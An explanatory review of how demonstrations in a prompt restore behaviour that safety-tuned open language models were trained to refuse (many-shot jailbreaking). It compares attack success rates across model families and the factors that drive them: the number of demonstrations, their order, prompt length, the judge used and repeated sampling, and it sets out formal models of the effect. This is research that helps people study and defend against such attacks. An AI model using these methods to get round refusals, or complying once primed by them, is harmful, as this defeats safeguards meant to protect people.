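# Why safety-tuned open language models differ in how easily examples in a prompt restore refused behaviour

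## How examples in a prompt can bring back what a model was trained to refuse

Given a passage, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software running the model picks one, appends it to the passage and repeats the process. Developers train most chat models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help making weapons. But many models comply when the prompt, meaning all the text before the model's answer, contains enough examples of an assistant complying with such requests. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this effect in models from four developers. It also occurs in open models, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output) anyone can download and run, though open models of similar size differ in how easily it happens.

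### How a model comes to refuse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a chat model. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months, the model learns to predict text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting base model will continue a recipe, a court judgment or a string of insults, because the collection contained all of these and no later training has yet made any of them less likely.

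Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers from the developer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and rewards make good answers more likely while penalties make bad ones less likely. When the rewards are based on people's judgements, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same request and adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

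A model can learn to refuse through any of these methods. The fine-tuning examples may pair harmful requests with polite refusals, the preferred answer in a pair may be the one that declines, or the model may be rewarded for refusing. This part of the work is called safety tuning, and a refused behaviour is something a model can do but has learned, through safety tuning, to decline. The amount of data can be tiny beside the billions or trillions of examples in pretraining. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) used 256 safety examples, and later up to 2,048, to compare answers that contained a refusal statement, a rationale or both. Models trained on rationales alone wrongly refused fewer harmless requests, so two safety-tuned models can have learned rather different behaviour. Safety tuning does not always aim for refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares OpenAI's o3, which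 had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, whose training concentrated on whether the answer itself was safe.

### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts that researchers first observed it widely in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which in some cases matched models fine-tuned on thousands of examples. For instance, after a series of English words with their French translations, a model will translate the next English word into French without being told to (Ackerman and Panickssery, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, 2025). Each example, a request together with its answer, is called a demonstration, or shot. Unlike fine-tuning, in-context learning leaves the model's weights unchanged, a basic difference that Janapati and Ji start from in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in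 Large Language Models*.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to refuse one harmless task, labelling film reviews as positive or negative. A user who asks for a label gets an apology. The user then writes a prompt containing thirty reviews with correct labels, followed by one unlabelled review. Fine-tuning has made an apology a likely continuation, but the examples make a label more likely. The apology may still be more likely than the label after two or three examples, but the label may be more likely after thirty. If the user starts a new prompt without the examples, the apology returns because the model has not changed.

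The example is invented, but *Representational de-collapse* reports a similar experiment. On a simple, controlled task, demonstrations in the prompt gradually overwrote what supervised fine-tuning had taught, and the overwriting increased with model size. This process is called in-context re-learning when it brings back behaviour that safety tuning taught the model to refuse.

*Many-shot jailbreaking* (Anthropic, 2024) reports that a safety-tuned model will probably still refuse after only a handful of demonstrations; the company tested up to 256. Anthropic regards the effect as a special case of in-context learning. Its main evidence is that, as demonstrations were added, prediction accuracy on harmless tasks such as answering trivia questions improved in the same mathematical pattern as harmful compliance. The similarity is suggestive, but two processes can follow similar curves without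 working the same way inside the model.

If ordinary in-context learning is at work, examples of refusals should make a model more likely to refuse, and mostly they do. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) gave models that operate software tools examples of harmful requests followed by refusals. On one benchmark, the share of safe responses reached 90 to 99%. But on another, the share for Qwen3-30B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell from 63% to 22%. The paper's explanation, that the refusal pattern probably confused the model, is a guess. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every model simply copies the examples in its prompt.

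### Suppressing a behaviour and removing it

A refused behaviour can return because training a model to decline a task does not always destroy its ability to do the task. The training may suppress the behaviour, making it unlikely in ordinary use, or remove the underlying ability altogether. A user who asks once and gets no help cannot tell which has happened. Examples in the prompt can make a suppressed behaviour likely again, but if the ability is gone, they would have to supply the missing knowledge.

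Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied what fine-tuning changes in models simple enough to analyse internally. In one experiment, they trained a model to count one symbol in a string, then fine-tuned it to count another. They arranged the new data so that the two counts always differed by the same amount, which meant the model could answer correctly by counting the original symbol and adding a constant. Across their experiments, fine-tuning typically kept the original ability and added a small change to it, which they call a wrapper. Deleting a few weights or neurons, or training the model a little further, was often enough to restore the old behaviour.

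Counting symbols is very different from refusing to help with a crime, and the experiment did not use prompts with demonstrations. Later research has applied the idea to safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites work arguing that safety fine-tuning often acts as a wrapper that suppresses abilities the model already has. Attempts to erase knowledge after pretraining have had a similar problem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that these "unlearning" methods hide hazardous knowledge more than they remove it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken some of the best of them.

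Filtering the pretraining data is more reliable because it keeps the ability from forming at all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which models with 6.9 billion weights, pretrained on filtered data, resisted 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

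Filtering has limits, though. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the research so far that filtering can build durable safeguards when it removes whole scientific or engineering domains, but not against simpler tendencies such as toxicity. A model that understands ordinary language can write an insult without any rare knowledge. Suppression is therefore the practical option for much of what developers want a model to decline. Tse and colleagues also note that a model that lacks dangerous knowledge may still use it when a document or search tool puts it in the prompt.

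### Fine-tuning and persuasion are different routes

Two other ways around a refusal are easy to confuse with in-context re-learning. One is to fine-tune the model again, which changes the weights, so the loosened behaviour persists in every later conversation. Fine-tuning can also loosen refusals by accident. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 models after further training on harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered had risen by at least 10 percentage points. Such results may not apply to examples in a prompt. *Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models* found that in-context learning relied more on expectations inherited from pretraining, while supervised fine-tuning suppressed features irrelevant to the task.

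The other route is persuasion over several turns. A user rewords a declined request or breaks it into smaller steps, each building on the model's replies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says these methods still sometimes succeed. In in-context re-learning, the user writes both the earlier requests and the earlier answers, and does not argue for complying. The two routes can overlap, because a model that has already given way several times in a real conversation has its own compliant answers in the prompt, where they can work as demonstrations. Length may matter too, since long conversations can weaken a model's adherence to its instructions. A careful experiment on demonstrations therefore has to separate the effect of their content from the effect of their length.

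### Two ways to measure the return

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. It is close to what people care about, but it depends on the choice of requests and on who or what judges the answers, often another language model. It can also stay at zero while compliant answers become more probable. Ackerman and Panickssery, for example, generated answers by always taking the most probable next token. Under that rule, a compliant opening can go from very unlikely to nearly as likely as a refusal without changing any output.

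Negative log-likelihood (NLL) picks up this hidden movement. The experimenter chooses a particular compliant answer in advance and calculates the probability that the model gives it after a given set of demonstrations and a request:

NLL = −ln P(answer | demonstrations, request)

A lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) means a more likely answer. Suppose ten demonstrations raise the probability of complying from one in a million to one in ten thousand. If answers to 200 test requests are sampled according to the model's probabilities, the expected number of compliant answers is still only 0.02, so the measured success rate will almost certainly be zero both with and without the demonstrations. The NLL, however, drops from 13.8 to 9.2. Anil and colleagues used log-probabilities because these can change measurably even when success is very rare.

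Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures only how likely a model is to give the answers the experimenter picked, though the model could comply in countless other wordings. Demonstrations may also make those answers more likely by showing their length and style, even if they don't change whether the model would refuse. NLL is most informative when reported with a success rate.

Testing a model with several different numbers of demonstrations gives two quantities that a single test cannot. The prior is the probability that the model gives to the refused behaviour with no demonstrations in the prompt. The slope is how quickly that probability rises as demonstrations are added. A model with a low prior may look very safe on ordinary requests but still have a steep slope.

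### Why open models depend on their own refusals

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can also screen prompts and outputs, suspend abusive accounts, and decide how much of the prompt a user may write. Anil and colleagues noted that consumer applications such as ChatGPT did not, at the time of their experiments, let users insert made-up assistant replies into the conversation history. Screening can be very effective against long series of examples. Anthropic reported that one technique for classifying and modifying prompts cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2% in one case.

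Someone who runs an open model themselves writes the entire prompt, including any text marked as the assistant's earlier words. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues describe such tools as trivial for users to disable. The developer also cannot monitor or recall downloaded copies. That leaves safety training, which Tse and colleagues go so far as to call the only mitigation that still applies after release.

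Demonstrations in a prompt matter even though the owner of a downloaded copy is free to fine-tune the refusals away. Many people have done so, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models altered specifically to disable safeguards. But fine-tuning takes skill and computing power, a good deal of both for the largest models, while a prompt takes neither. Many people also use open models through a hosting service, where they can write a prompt but cannot change the weights. If the host has added no screening, the model's own refusals are the only safeguard.

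After a few demonstrations, some open models resume behaviour they were trained to refuse, while others of similar size need many more or rarely resume it at all. Researchers' findings suggest four explanations for this difference, each of which may be partly true.

- **Starting probability:** safety tuning lowers the prior by different amounts, so some models have further to go before compliance becomes likely.
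- **Base model:** pretraining leaves models with different abilities and different aptitudes for in-context learning, and these persist beneath the safety tuning.
- **Safety data and method:** what the training examples contain, and whether the developer uses SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning, affects how well refusals hold up against demonstrations.
- **Treatment of the examples:** models differ in whether they take earlier answers as a pattern to continue or as material to read, a distinction that mattered in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), where identical harmful answers led to reckless advice when they served as demonstrations but not when they appeared as excerpts from a third party.

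## How much open models of similar size differ

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) made the closest comparison of open models of one size in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. They tested three models with about seven billion weights each: Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat, Alibaba's Qwen-7B-chat, and Vicuna-7B v1.5, which university researchers built on Llama 2. The models are now old, but the experiment is still useful because it raised the number of demonstrations step by step while keeping model size nearly constant.

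Wei and colleagues randomly drew 20 harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection of about 500, and attacked Vicuna-7B to get harmful answers to them. They placed up to 15 of these request-answer pairs before each test request. The test requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, a newer benchmark that also includes requests to violate copyright. The table shows attack success rates averaged over three repetitions.

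| Demonstrations | Vicuna, AdvBench | Llama-2, AdvBench | Qwen, AdvBench | Vicuna, HarmBench | Llama-2, HarmBench | Qwen, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 19% | 3% | 9% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 24% | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 59% | 38% | 43% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 60% | 50% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | – | 55% | 62% | – | 53% |

Without demonstrations the three models look almost identical on AdvBench. With ten, their success rates run from 50% to 87%.

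Whether Llama-2 or Qwen looks safer depends on the number of demonstrations in the prompt. With five demonstrations, Llama-2 answered 12% of the AdvBench requests and Qwen 43%. With ten, Llama-2 answered 58% and Qwen 50%. On HarmBench, Qwen's rate is higher at zero and five demonstrations, and Llama-2's is higher at one and ten. These gaps are only 4 to 9 points, and Wei and colleagues report averages without the spread between repetitions, so a different choice of demonstrations might reverse some of them. The 31-point gap on AdvBench at five demonstrations is much harder to attribute to chance.

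If two models differed only in their prior, and every request were equally hard for both, the model with the lower success rate at the start would not overtake the other. The crossing on AdvBench therefore suggests a difference in slope, but only weakly, because a success rate can jump even when the underlying probabilities rise steadily. There is less sign of a difference on HarmBench, where ten demonstrations raised Vicuna's rate by 41 points, Llama-2's by 47 and Qwen's by 37.

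### Llama-2's advantage shrinks against demonstrations

Wei and colleagues also compared demonstrations with six other attacks on HarmBench, most of which search automatically for wording that gets past a refusal. They added a fourth model of the same size, from Mistral. The middle column below shows each model's average rate across the six attacks.

| Model | Six other attacks, average | Demonstrations |
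|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.0% | 62% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 15.5% | 50% |
| Qwen-7B-chat | 50.0% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B v2 | 64.5% | 69% |

Llama-2 was far safer than Vicuna against the other attacks, with gaps of 33 to 65 points. Against demonstrations the gap was 12 points, and even this overstates Llama-2's advantage because Vicuna received more demonstrations. Each model was given as many as would fit in its prompt, which was ten for Llama-2 and fifteen for Vicuna. With ten each, the gap is 10 points.

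Demonstrations worked about as well as the average of the other attacks on Vicuna, Qwen and Mistral, but more than three times as well on Llama-2. Whatever protected Llama-2 from cleverly worded requests gave it much less protection from examples, so resistance to one kind of attack is a poor guide to resistance to the other. Wei and colleagues ran the demonstration tests themselves but took the other figures from HarmBench's published results. Differences in set-up could account for a few points but are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

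### How far the comparison holds

The three models could read at most 4,096 tokens, which left room for no more than 15 demonstrations. Vicuna's rate had nearly levelled off by then, but Llama-2's was still climbing steeply at ten, the most that would fit. Stopping early can be misleading. GPT-4, a closed model that Wei and colleagues also tested, had an AdvBench rate of 1% at five demonstrations, 46% at ten and 79% at fifteen.

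Llama-2 ran out of room first because of its long system message, the text a developer puts at the start of a prompt to tell the model how to behave. Meta's default message for Llama-2 asks for safe answers and warns against harmful ones. Wei and colleagues kept each developer's official message, which is reasonable if the aim is to test models as people received them. Llama-2's low rate at five demonstrations therefore reflects both the model and its message. The message may have provided some of the protection, in which case the rate would have been higher without it.

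The two benchmarks also differ in how they count a success. For AdvBench, Wei and colleagues searched each answer for stock refusal phrases and also had a language model trained to judge harmfulness assess it. A person decided when the two methods disagreed. For HarmBench, they used only the trained judge. The requests differ too. Vicuna answered 19% of HarmBench requests without demonstrations, compared with 1% of AdvBench requests. Success rates from the two benchmarks are therefore not interchangeable.

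The demonstration answers also came from Vicuna-7B, so they may resemble its usual output, and a model may more readily continue a pattern in its own style. That would raise Vicuna's success rate and exaggerate the gap between it and the other two models. This is an inference, because Wei and colleagues did not repeat the test with answers from another model. They also give the Qwen model two different names, so its exact version is uncertain.

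### Different judges and different budgets

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) later tested two of the same model families and got very different results. They placed 20 demonstrations before each of 50 AdvBench requests and had three automatic judges score the answers. The first judge looked only for refusal phrases, the second was a trained classifier, and the third was a larger Qwen model following written criteria for how specific and convincing an answer was.

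| Model | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Model with written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 40% | 4% | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2% | 0% | 2% |

Llama-2's rate of 0% conflicts with the 58% that Wei and colleagues measured with half as many demonstrations. Fifty requests is a small sample, but a model that complied with 58% of them would almost never refuse all fifty. The most likely cause is prompt length. Nguyen and colleagues limited Llama-2 and Vicuna to 2,048 tokens, half of what Wei and colleagues had used, so the software may have cut off many of the 20 demonstrations before they reached the models. If so, the experiment understates how much demonstrations can affect these two models. Truncation would also explain why Vicuna's rate under the third judge rose only from 24% without demonstrations to 44% with them.

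The studies also used different requests. Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of AdvBench without duplicates or near-duplicates. Wei and colleagues took both their demonstrations and their test requests from the full collection, so some prompts may have contained an answer to almost the same request as the one being tested. This could have inflated all their AdvBench rates, and may help explain why Vicuna reached 87% on AdvBench but only 60% on HarmBench.

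The measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. In the table, Vicuna's rate was 4% according to the classifier and 44% according to the larger model. No judge was always the strictest. When Nguyen and colleagues translated the requests into languages with little training data, the search for refusal phrases counted 96.0% as successes across the three models, while the judge with written criteria counted 2.7%. They read Vicuna's final answers and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English. The phrase search counts such answers as successes because they contain no refusal, even though they don't help with the request.

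The number of attempts matters as well. If a model complies with a request with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance that it complies at least once in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* at 1%, this chance reaches about 60% after 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama-2 each of the 50 requests 100 times, with no demonstrations and no rewording. On a single try, no judge had found a success. After 100 tries, the judge with written criteria found at least one success for half the requests, and an informal check by hand found about 42%. So two studies can rank the same models differently just because one allowed more attempts.

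*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys of attacks on language models and found that 20 relied on the success rate alone. In the paper's own tests, other measures, such as how much an attack's success varied between requests, often contradicted what the success rate suggested.

### Newer open models

Models released since 2024 still differ widely, though the order has changed. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two 2024 models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before adding any defence. With harmful demonstrations in the prompt, Llama-3.1 answered 63.5% of the HarmBench requests and Qwen2.5 answered 39.5%. On AdvBench the rates were 74.8% and 43.5%. Meta's model was now the more vulnerable of the two, so a company's earlier models are not a reliable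 guide to how its next one will behave.

It is unclear how many demonstrations these rates required. Chen and colleagues label them as results for 32, but when discussing longer prompts they report Llama-3.1's 63.5% at 64 demonstrations and a rise for Qwen2.5 from 22.0% at 32 to 39.5% at 256. The HarmBench figures may therefore be each model's highest rate rather than rates at an equal number of demonstrations. If so, Llama-3.1 peaked early, while Qwen2.5 was still becoming more compliant at the longest prompt tested. DeepSeek-V3, an open model many times larger, reached only 12.1% at 256.

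Llama-3.1 was also more vulnerable than Qwen2.5 to each of the other attacks that Chen and colleagues tried, by 18 to 28 points on HarmBench, compared with 24 points for plain demonstrations. The difference between these two newer models therefore seems to apply to attacks in general, whereas Llama-2's weakness was specific to demonstrations.

The best evidence on current open models comes from *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026). Dai and Patel tested two models of almost the same size, Google's Gemma-4-31B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-3.1-32B, along with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and the older Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts contained 4 to 128 demonstrations of an assistant answering harmful requests, harmless requests or a mixture of both. They ran each of the 1,404 harmful test requests with two random selections of demonstrations.

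With no demonstrations, the models complied with these shares of the requests:

- GPT-OSS-20B: 10.3%
- OLMo-3.1-32B: 15.7%
- Gemma-4-31B: 22.4%
- Llama-3.1-8B: 33.8%

These rates count every answer that the judge did not classify as a refusal, including useless ones, so they are higher than rates of harmful help would be. Compliance in Gemma, OLMo and Llama-3.1 rose as the share of harmful demonstrations grew. Compliance in GPT-OSS-20B barely changed, even with 128 demonstrations.

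Dai and Patel gave the models 64 demonstrations, between a quarter and three quarters of them harmful. Gemma's compliance rose 34 to 42 points above its starting rate, depending on the mixture, while Llama-3.1's change ranged from a fall of 10.5 points to a rise of 17. Gemma started well below Llama-3.1 but ended above it in every mixture, so the starting order again did not last. OLMo's increase was moderate, so two models with nearly the same number of weights reacted quite differently to the same examples.

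The size of that difference depends on the order of the examples. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, changing the order changed Gemma's compliance by 35 percentage points, Llama-3.1's by about 19 and OLMo's by about 13. Gemma was most compliant when the harmful examples came last. When only 16 of the 64 were harmful, it complied with 51.1% of requests in that order and with 22% to 32% in the others. Its rate without any examples was 22.4%, so a tester who had picked another order could have concluded that the examples had little effect.

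The origin of the demonstration answers may have raised Vicuna's rate, but GPT-OSS-20B's result shows that origin alone is not enough to undo a model's refusals. Dai and Patel produced their demonstration answers with a copy of GPT-OSS-20B that had been modified to stop refusing. If examples in a model's own style were always the most effective, the original GPT-OSS-20B should have been especially easy to sway, but it was the hardest of the models tested.

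Models that process images as well as text depend on the examples in a similar way. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, studied several, including Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. Attack success rose with the number of harmful demonstrations, their share of the prompt, their strength and the variety of their topics. Two studies that both report a rate "at 32 demonstrations" may therefore have used prompts that differ greatly in how strongly they encourage compliance. The open models in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, for instance, mostly refused when given its demonstrations.

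### Attacks over several turns

Comparisons of open models often use a different kind of test. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models for Cisco, which sells AI security products. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts and also had an automated attacker steer it through multi-turn conversations. Because the attacker adapted to the model's real replies, the results measure susceptibility to persuasion more than in-context re-learning.

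The average attack success rate was 13% for single prompts and 64% for conversations. Conversations succeeded 86.2% of the time against Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and 25.9% of the time against Google's Gemma-3-1B, although single prompts succeeded more often against Gemma. Chang and colleagues infer that developers' priorities explain much of the variation. But the models ranged from one billion weights to hundreds of billions, and attacks on a very small model may fail partly because it cannot write a useful harmful answer.

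This test also included GPT-OSS-20B. Attacks on it succeeded 6.4% of the time with single prompts and 39.7% with conversations, whereas Dai and Patel found that even 128 demonstrations hardly changed its behaviour. The two studies used different requests and judges, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that a model can resist examples in a prompt and still comply when an attacker adapts to its replies.

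## First explanation: safety tuning lowers the starting probability

The simplest explanation is that safety tuning makes a model less likely to comply at the outset and changes little else. In-context learning would then work on a refused behaviour just as it works on translation or trivia. If each demonstration has about the same effect in every model of a given size, those models differ mainly in their prior probability of complying, and therefore in how many demonstrations they need.

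This is plausible because a model can learn to refuse a single harmful request without learning to ignore a long series of earlier compliant answers. Ackerman and Panickssery also conclude that the weakness does not depend on a particular training regimen, because it appears in models from several developers.

### A harmful part and a safe part

Wei and colleagues turned the idea into a theorem. They treat a safety-tuned model as a blend of two imaginary models, one that complies with harmful requests and one that declines them:

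P = λ·P_H + (1 − λ)·P_S

P is the probability that the real model gives to a piece of text, and P_H and P_S are the probabilities that its harmful and safe parts give to the same text. The weight of the harmful part, λ, is between 0 and 1. Safety tuning makes λ small, but Wei and colleagues doubt that λ can reach exactly zero, because the training text contains toxic material and natural language is complex.

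A demonstration is evidence about which part is the better predictor of the prompt. An answer that complies with a harmful request is likely under P_H and unlikely under P_S, so after reading one, the blend leans further towards the harmful part. Three assumptions make the size of this shift easy to calculate:

- Both parts give the same probability to any request, so only the answers count as evidence.
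- Within each part, earlier exchanges have no effect on the answer to a new request. Demonstrations can change only the balance between the two parts.
- The two parts are easy enough to tell apart. The harmful part's most likely answer to a harmful request is more than e^Δ times as probable under P_H as under P_S, where Δ is some positive number.

Each demonstration then multiplies the odds in favour of the harmful part by at least e^Δ. The odds start at λ/(1 − λ), so after *k* demonstrations they are at least

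(λ / (1 − λ)) · e^(kΔ)

The last step goes from odds to harm. Wei and colleagues give every answer a harmfulness score between 0 and 1, then compare the real model's expected score with that of the harmful part alone. They prove that the real model falls short by at most (2/λ)·e^(−kΔ). To keep this shortfall within a chosen tolerance ε, it is enough to have

k ≥ (1/Δ) · (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

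If Δ is 1, ε is 0.1 and λ is 0.01, the three logarithms add up to 0.69 + 4.61 + 2.30 = 7.6, so 8 demonstrations are enough. If more safety tuning cuts λ to 0.0001, making the harmful part a hundred times less likely, the sum rises to 12.2 and the number of demonstrations to 13, only five more. Every further tenfold cut in λ adds only 2.3/Δ.

These numbers of demonstrations are enough, but sometimes fewer will do. In the same example, the two parts could be equally likely after about five demonstrations in the first case and nine in the second.

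The theorem also covers demonstrations of refusals, with ln(1/(1 − λ)) replacing ln(1/λ). This term is almost zero in a safety-tuned model, so three or four refusals are enough with the same Δ and ε. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, adding two refusals to the prompt cut the success rate of one automated attack on Vicuna from 60% to 4%.

They also put two refusals before ten harmful demonstrations. The attack success rate against Vicuna on AdvBench was then 56%, between the 45% for five harmful demonstrations alone and the 87% for ten. This is roughly what the theorem's assumptions imply if each refusal cancels one compliant answer.

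Other results fit the assumptions badly. If demonstrations change only the balance between two fixed parts, they should work equally well whether or not they share the final request's topic, but Anil and colleagues found that topic can matter. When the final request was about deception, demonstrations about discrimination alone did not work, while a varied set that left out deception worked about as well as one that included it. The order of the demonstrations should not matter either, because multiplying the same factors in a different order gives the same odds, but it had a large effect on Gemma's compliance in Dai and Patel's experiment.

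### The power law

Anil and colleagues looked for a formula that fitted their measurements. They found that the average NLL of a harmful answer fell with the number of demonstrations *n* according to a power law:

NLL = C·n^(−α) + K

C sets the height of the curve, the exponent α sets how fast it falls, and K is the floor it approaches as demonstrations accumulate. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, with C setting its intercept and α its steepness. α therefore describes the slope defined earlier, and C stands in for the prior, though only loosely, because the formula gives an infinite NLL when there are no demonstrations.

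Anil and colleagues analysed a simplified network to see how such a curve could arise. One component of the network averages information from all the examples in the prompt. As the number of examples, n, grows, this average stabilises, and the gap between the expected success rate and its final value shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They did not test whether real models work this way.

The strongest evidence for the first explanation comes from measurements of the curve at several points during ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. The harmful behaviour was insulting answers and, for reinforcement learning, deceptive ones too. Both kinds of training raised the intercept, but neither lowered the exponent or shifted K significantly. Harmful answers started out less likely, but additional demonstrations raised their probability as before.

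Reinforcement learning can also make a model's probabilities more extreme in general, which could raise the NLL of any unusual answer. Anil and colleagues tested this by recalculating the NLL with the probabilities flattened to different degrees. The best setting lowered the intercept by much less than it had risen during training, so more extreme probabilities were not the main cause of the rise.

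Following the same model through training is a better test than comparing finished models, which differ in many ways. But the models tested were Anthropic's closed models, and the result covers ordinary tuning, not training aimed at the demonstrations themselves.

### How much protection a lower prior buys

The mixture theorem and the power law both imply that enough demonstrations will overcome a low prior. They disagree about how many that is. Take the power law with K at zero, and suppose that a model complies once its NLL has dropped to some level L. Solving for *n* gives

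n = (C/L)^(1/α)

If safety tuning doubles C, the number of demonstrations needed to restore the refused behaviour grows by a factor of 2^(1/α), which is 2 when α is 1, 4 when α is 0.5, and 16 when α is 0.25. In the mixture theorem, stronger tuning adds to the number needed instead of multiplying it.

The table compares the mixture and the power law for the same reductions in starting probability. The power-law figures are based on the assumptions that C rises in proportion to the starting NLL and that the first model needs 8 demonstrations, as in the mixture example.

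| Starting probability | Mixture theorem (Δ = 1, ε = 0.1) | Power law (α = 0.5, K = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13 | 32 |
| 1 in 100 million | 22 | 128 |

If a model's prompt has room for only 15 demonstrations, extra tuning that raises the number needed from 13 to 32 is enough to stop the attack. Anil and colleagues accept that raising the intercept might adequately defend models with short prompts, but they are more doubtful about it as a long-term solution, partly because combining demonstrations with another kind of attack can lower the intercept again.

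The formulas disagree because under the mixture theorem every demonstration adds at least a fixed amount of evidence, whereas under the power law each one adds less than the one before. Anil and colleagues' success rates point to diminishing returns. On requests for deceptive content, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers 6% of the time with 16 demonstrations, 18% with 32, 37% with 64 and 51% with 128. Going from 16 to 32 multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by 3.6. Going from 64 to 128 added four times as many demonstrations but multiplied the odds by only 1.8, rather than the roughly 170 expected if every demonstration had counted equally.

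Part of this slowdown may come from averaging. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and once a model answers the easier ones, the overall rate rises more slowly even if nothing has changed for the rest.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combined the two approaches. They kept the idea of a prior that evidence can overturn, but let the evidence from each new example shrink:

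log-odds of the demonstrated behaviour = b + γ·n^(1−β)

Here *b* is the log-odds before any examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and β, between 0 and 1, is the rate at which additional examples lose force. With β at zero, every example counts equally, as in the simplest version of the mixture model. The behaviour becomes more likely than not when

n > (−b/γ)^(1/(1−β))

When β is 0.5, doubling the distance the examples have to make up (−b) quadruples the number of examples needed, the same factor as in the power-law column of the table.

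Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on three instruction-tuned open models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each prompt contained up to 128 examples in which the assistant answered as, for instance, a psychopath or a narcissist would, followed by a yes-or-no question about whether the model would say a certain statement. Post-training makes such answers unlikely, but these models can still learn to give them from examples.

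The researchers also changed the starting probability directly with activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activity to make one kind of answer more likely. Steering towards the persona reduced the number of examples needed, and steering away from it increased the number. The formula treats steering as a change in *b* alone. On data not used to fit the formula, the correlation between the predicted and measured numbers of examples was 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen.

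Changing the starting probability can therefore greatly alter how many examples a model needs, even if it learns from them in the same way. The experiment does not show that safety tuning changes only the starting probability. Answering "yes" to a statement about one's personality is also a much simpler behaviour than writing a harmful answer.

### Separating the prior from the learning

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to measure the two separately. Like Wei and colleagues, they treat a language model as uncertain about which of several tasks it is looking at. With two tasks, their law for the probability of the next example after *n* examples is

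(ρ₁·p₁^(κn+1) + ρ₂·p₂^(κn+1)) / (ρ₁·p₁^(κn) + ρ₂·p₂^(κn))

The symbols have these meanings:

- ρ₁ is the prior weight of the demonstrated task, and ρ₂ is the weight of the alternative.
- p₁ is the probability of a typical example under the demonstrated task, and p₂ is its probability under the alternative.
- κ is the efficiency of learning, meaning how much one example counts.

The whole expression is a weighted average of p₁ and p₂. It moves towards p₁ as examples are added, because each one multiplies the odds of the demonstrated task by (p₁/p₂)^κ. The quantity κ·ln(p₁/p₂) therefore has the same role as Δ in the mixture theorem. If safety tuning changes only the prior, fitting the law before and after tuning should give a different ρ₁ but the same p₁, p₂ and κ.

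Arora and colleagues first tried this on small networks that they trained from scratch. The training data were artificial strings, drawn in equal proportions from five random processes with different patterns. A network had to infer from a few example strings which process had produced them. The networks had up to 16 layers, and only those with at least three learned to do this. The fitted priors were roughly equal for the five processes, matching the training data, which suggests that the law can recover the true priors.

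They then used SFT to make the networks favour one source, so that the other four stood in for refused behaviours. A small amount of fine-tuning shifted the prior strongly towards the favoured source but left the networks' knowledge of the others largely intact. Examples could bring the other sources back, as the first explanation predicts.

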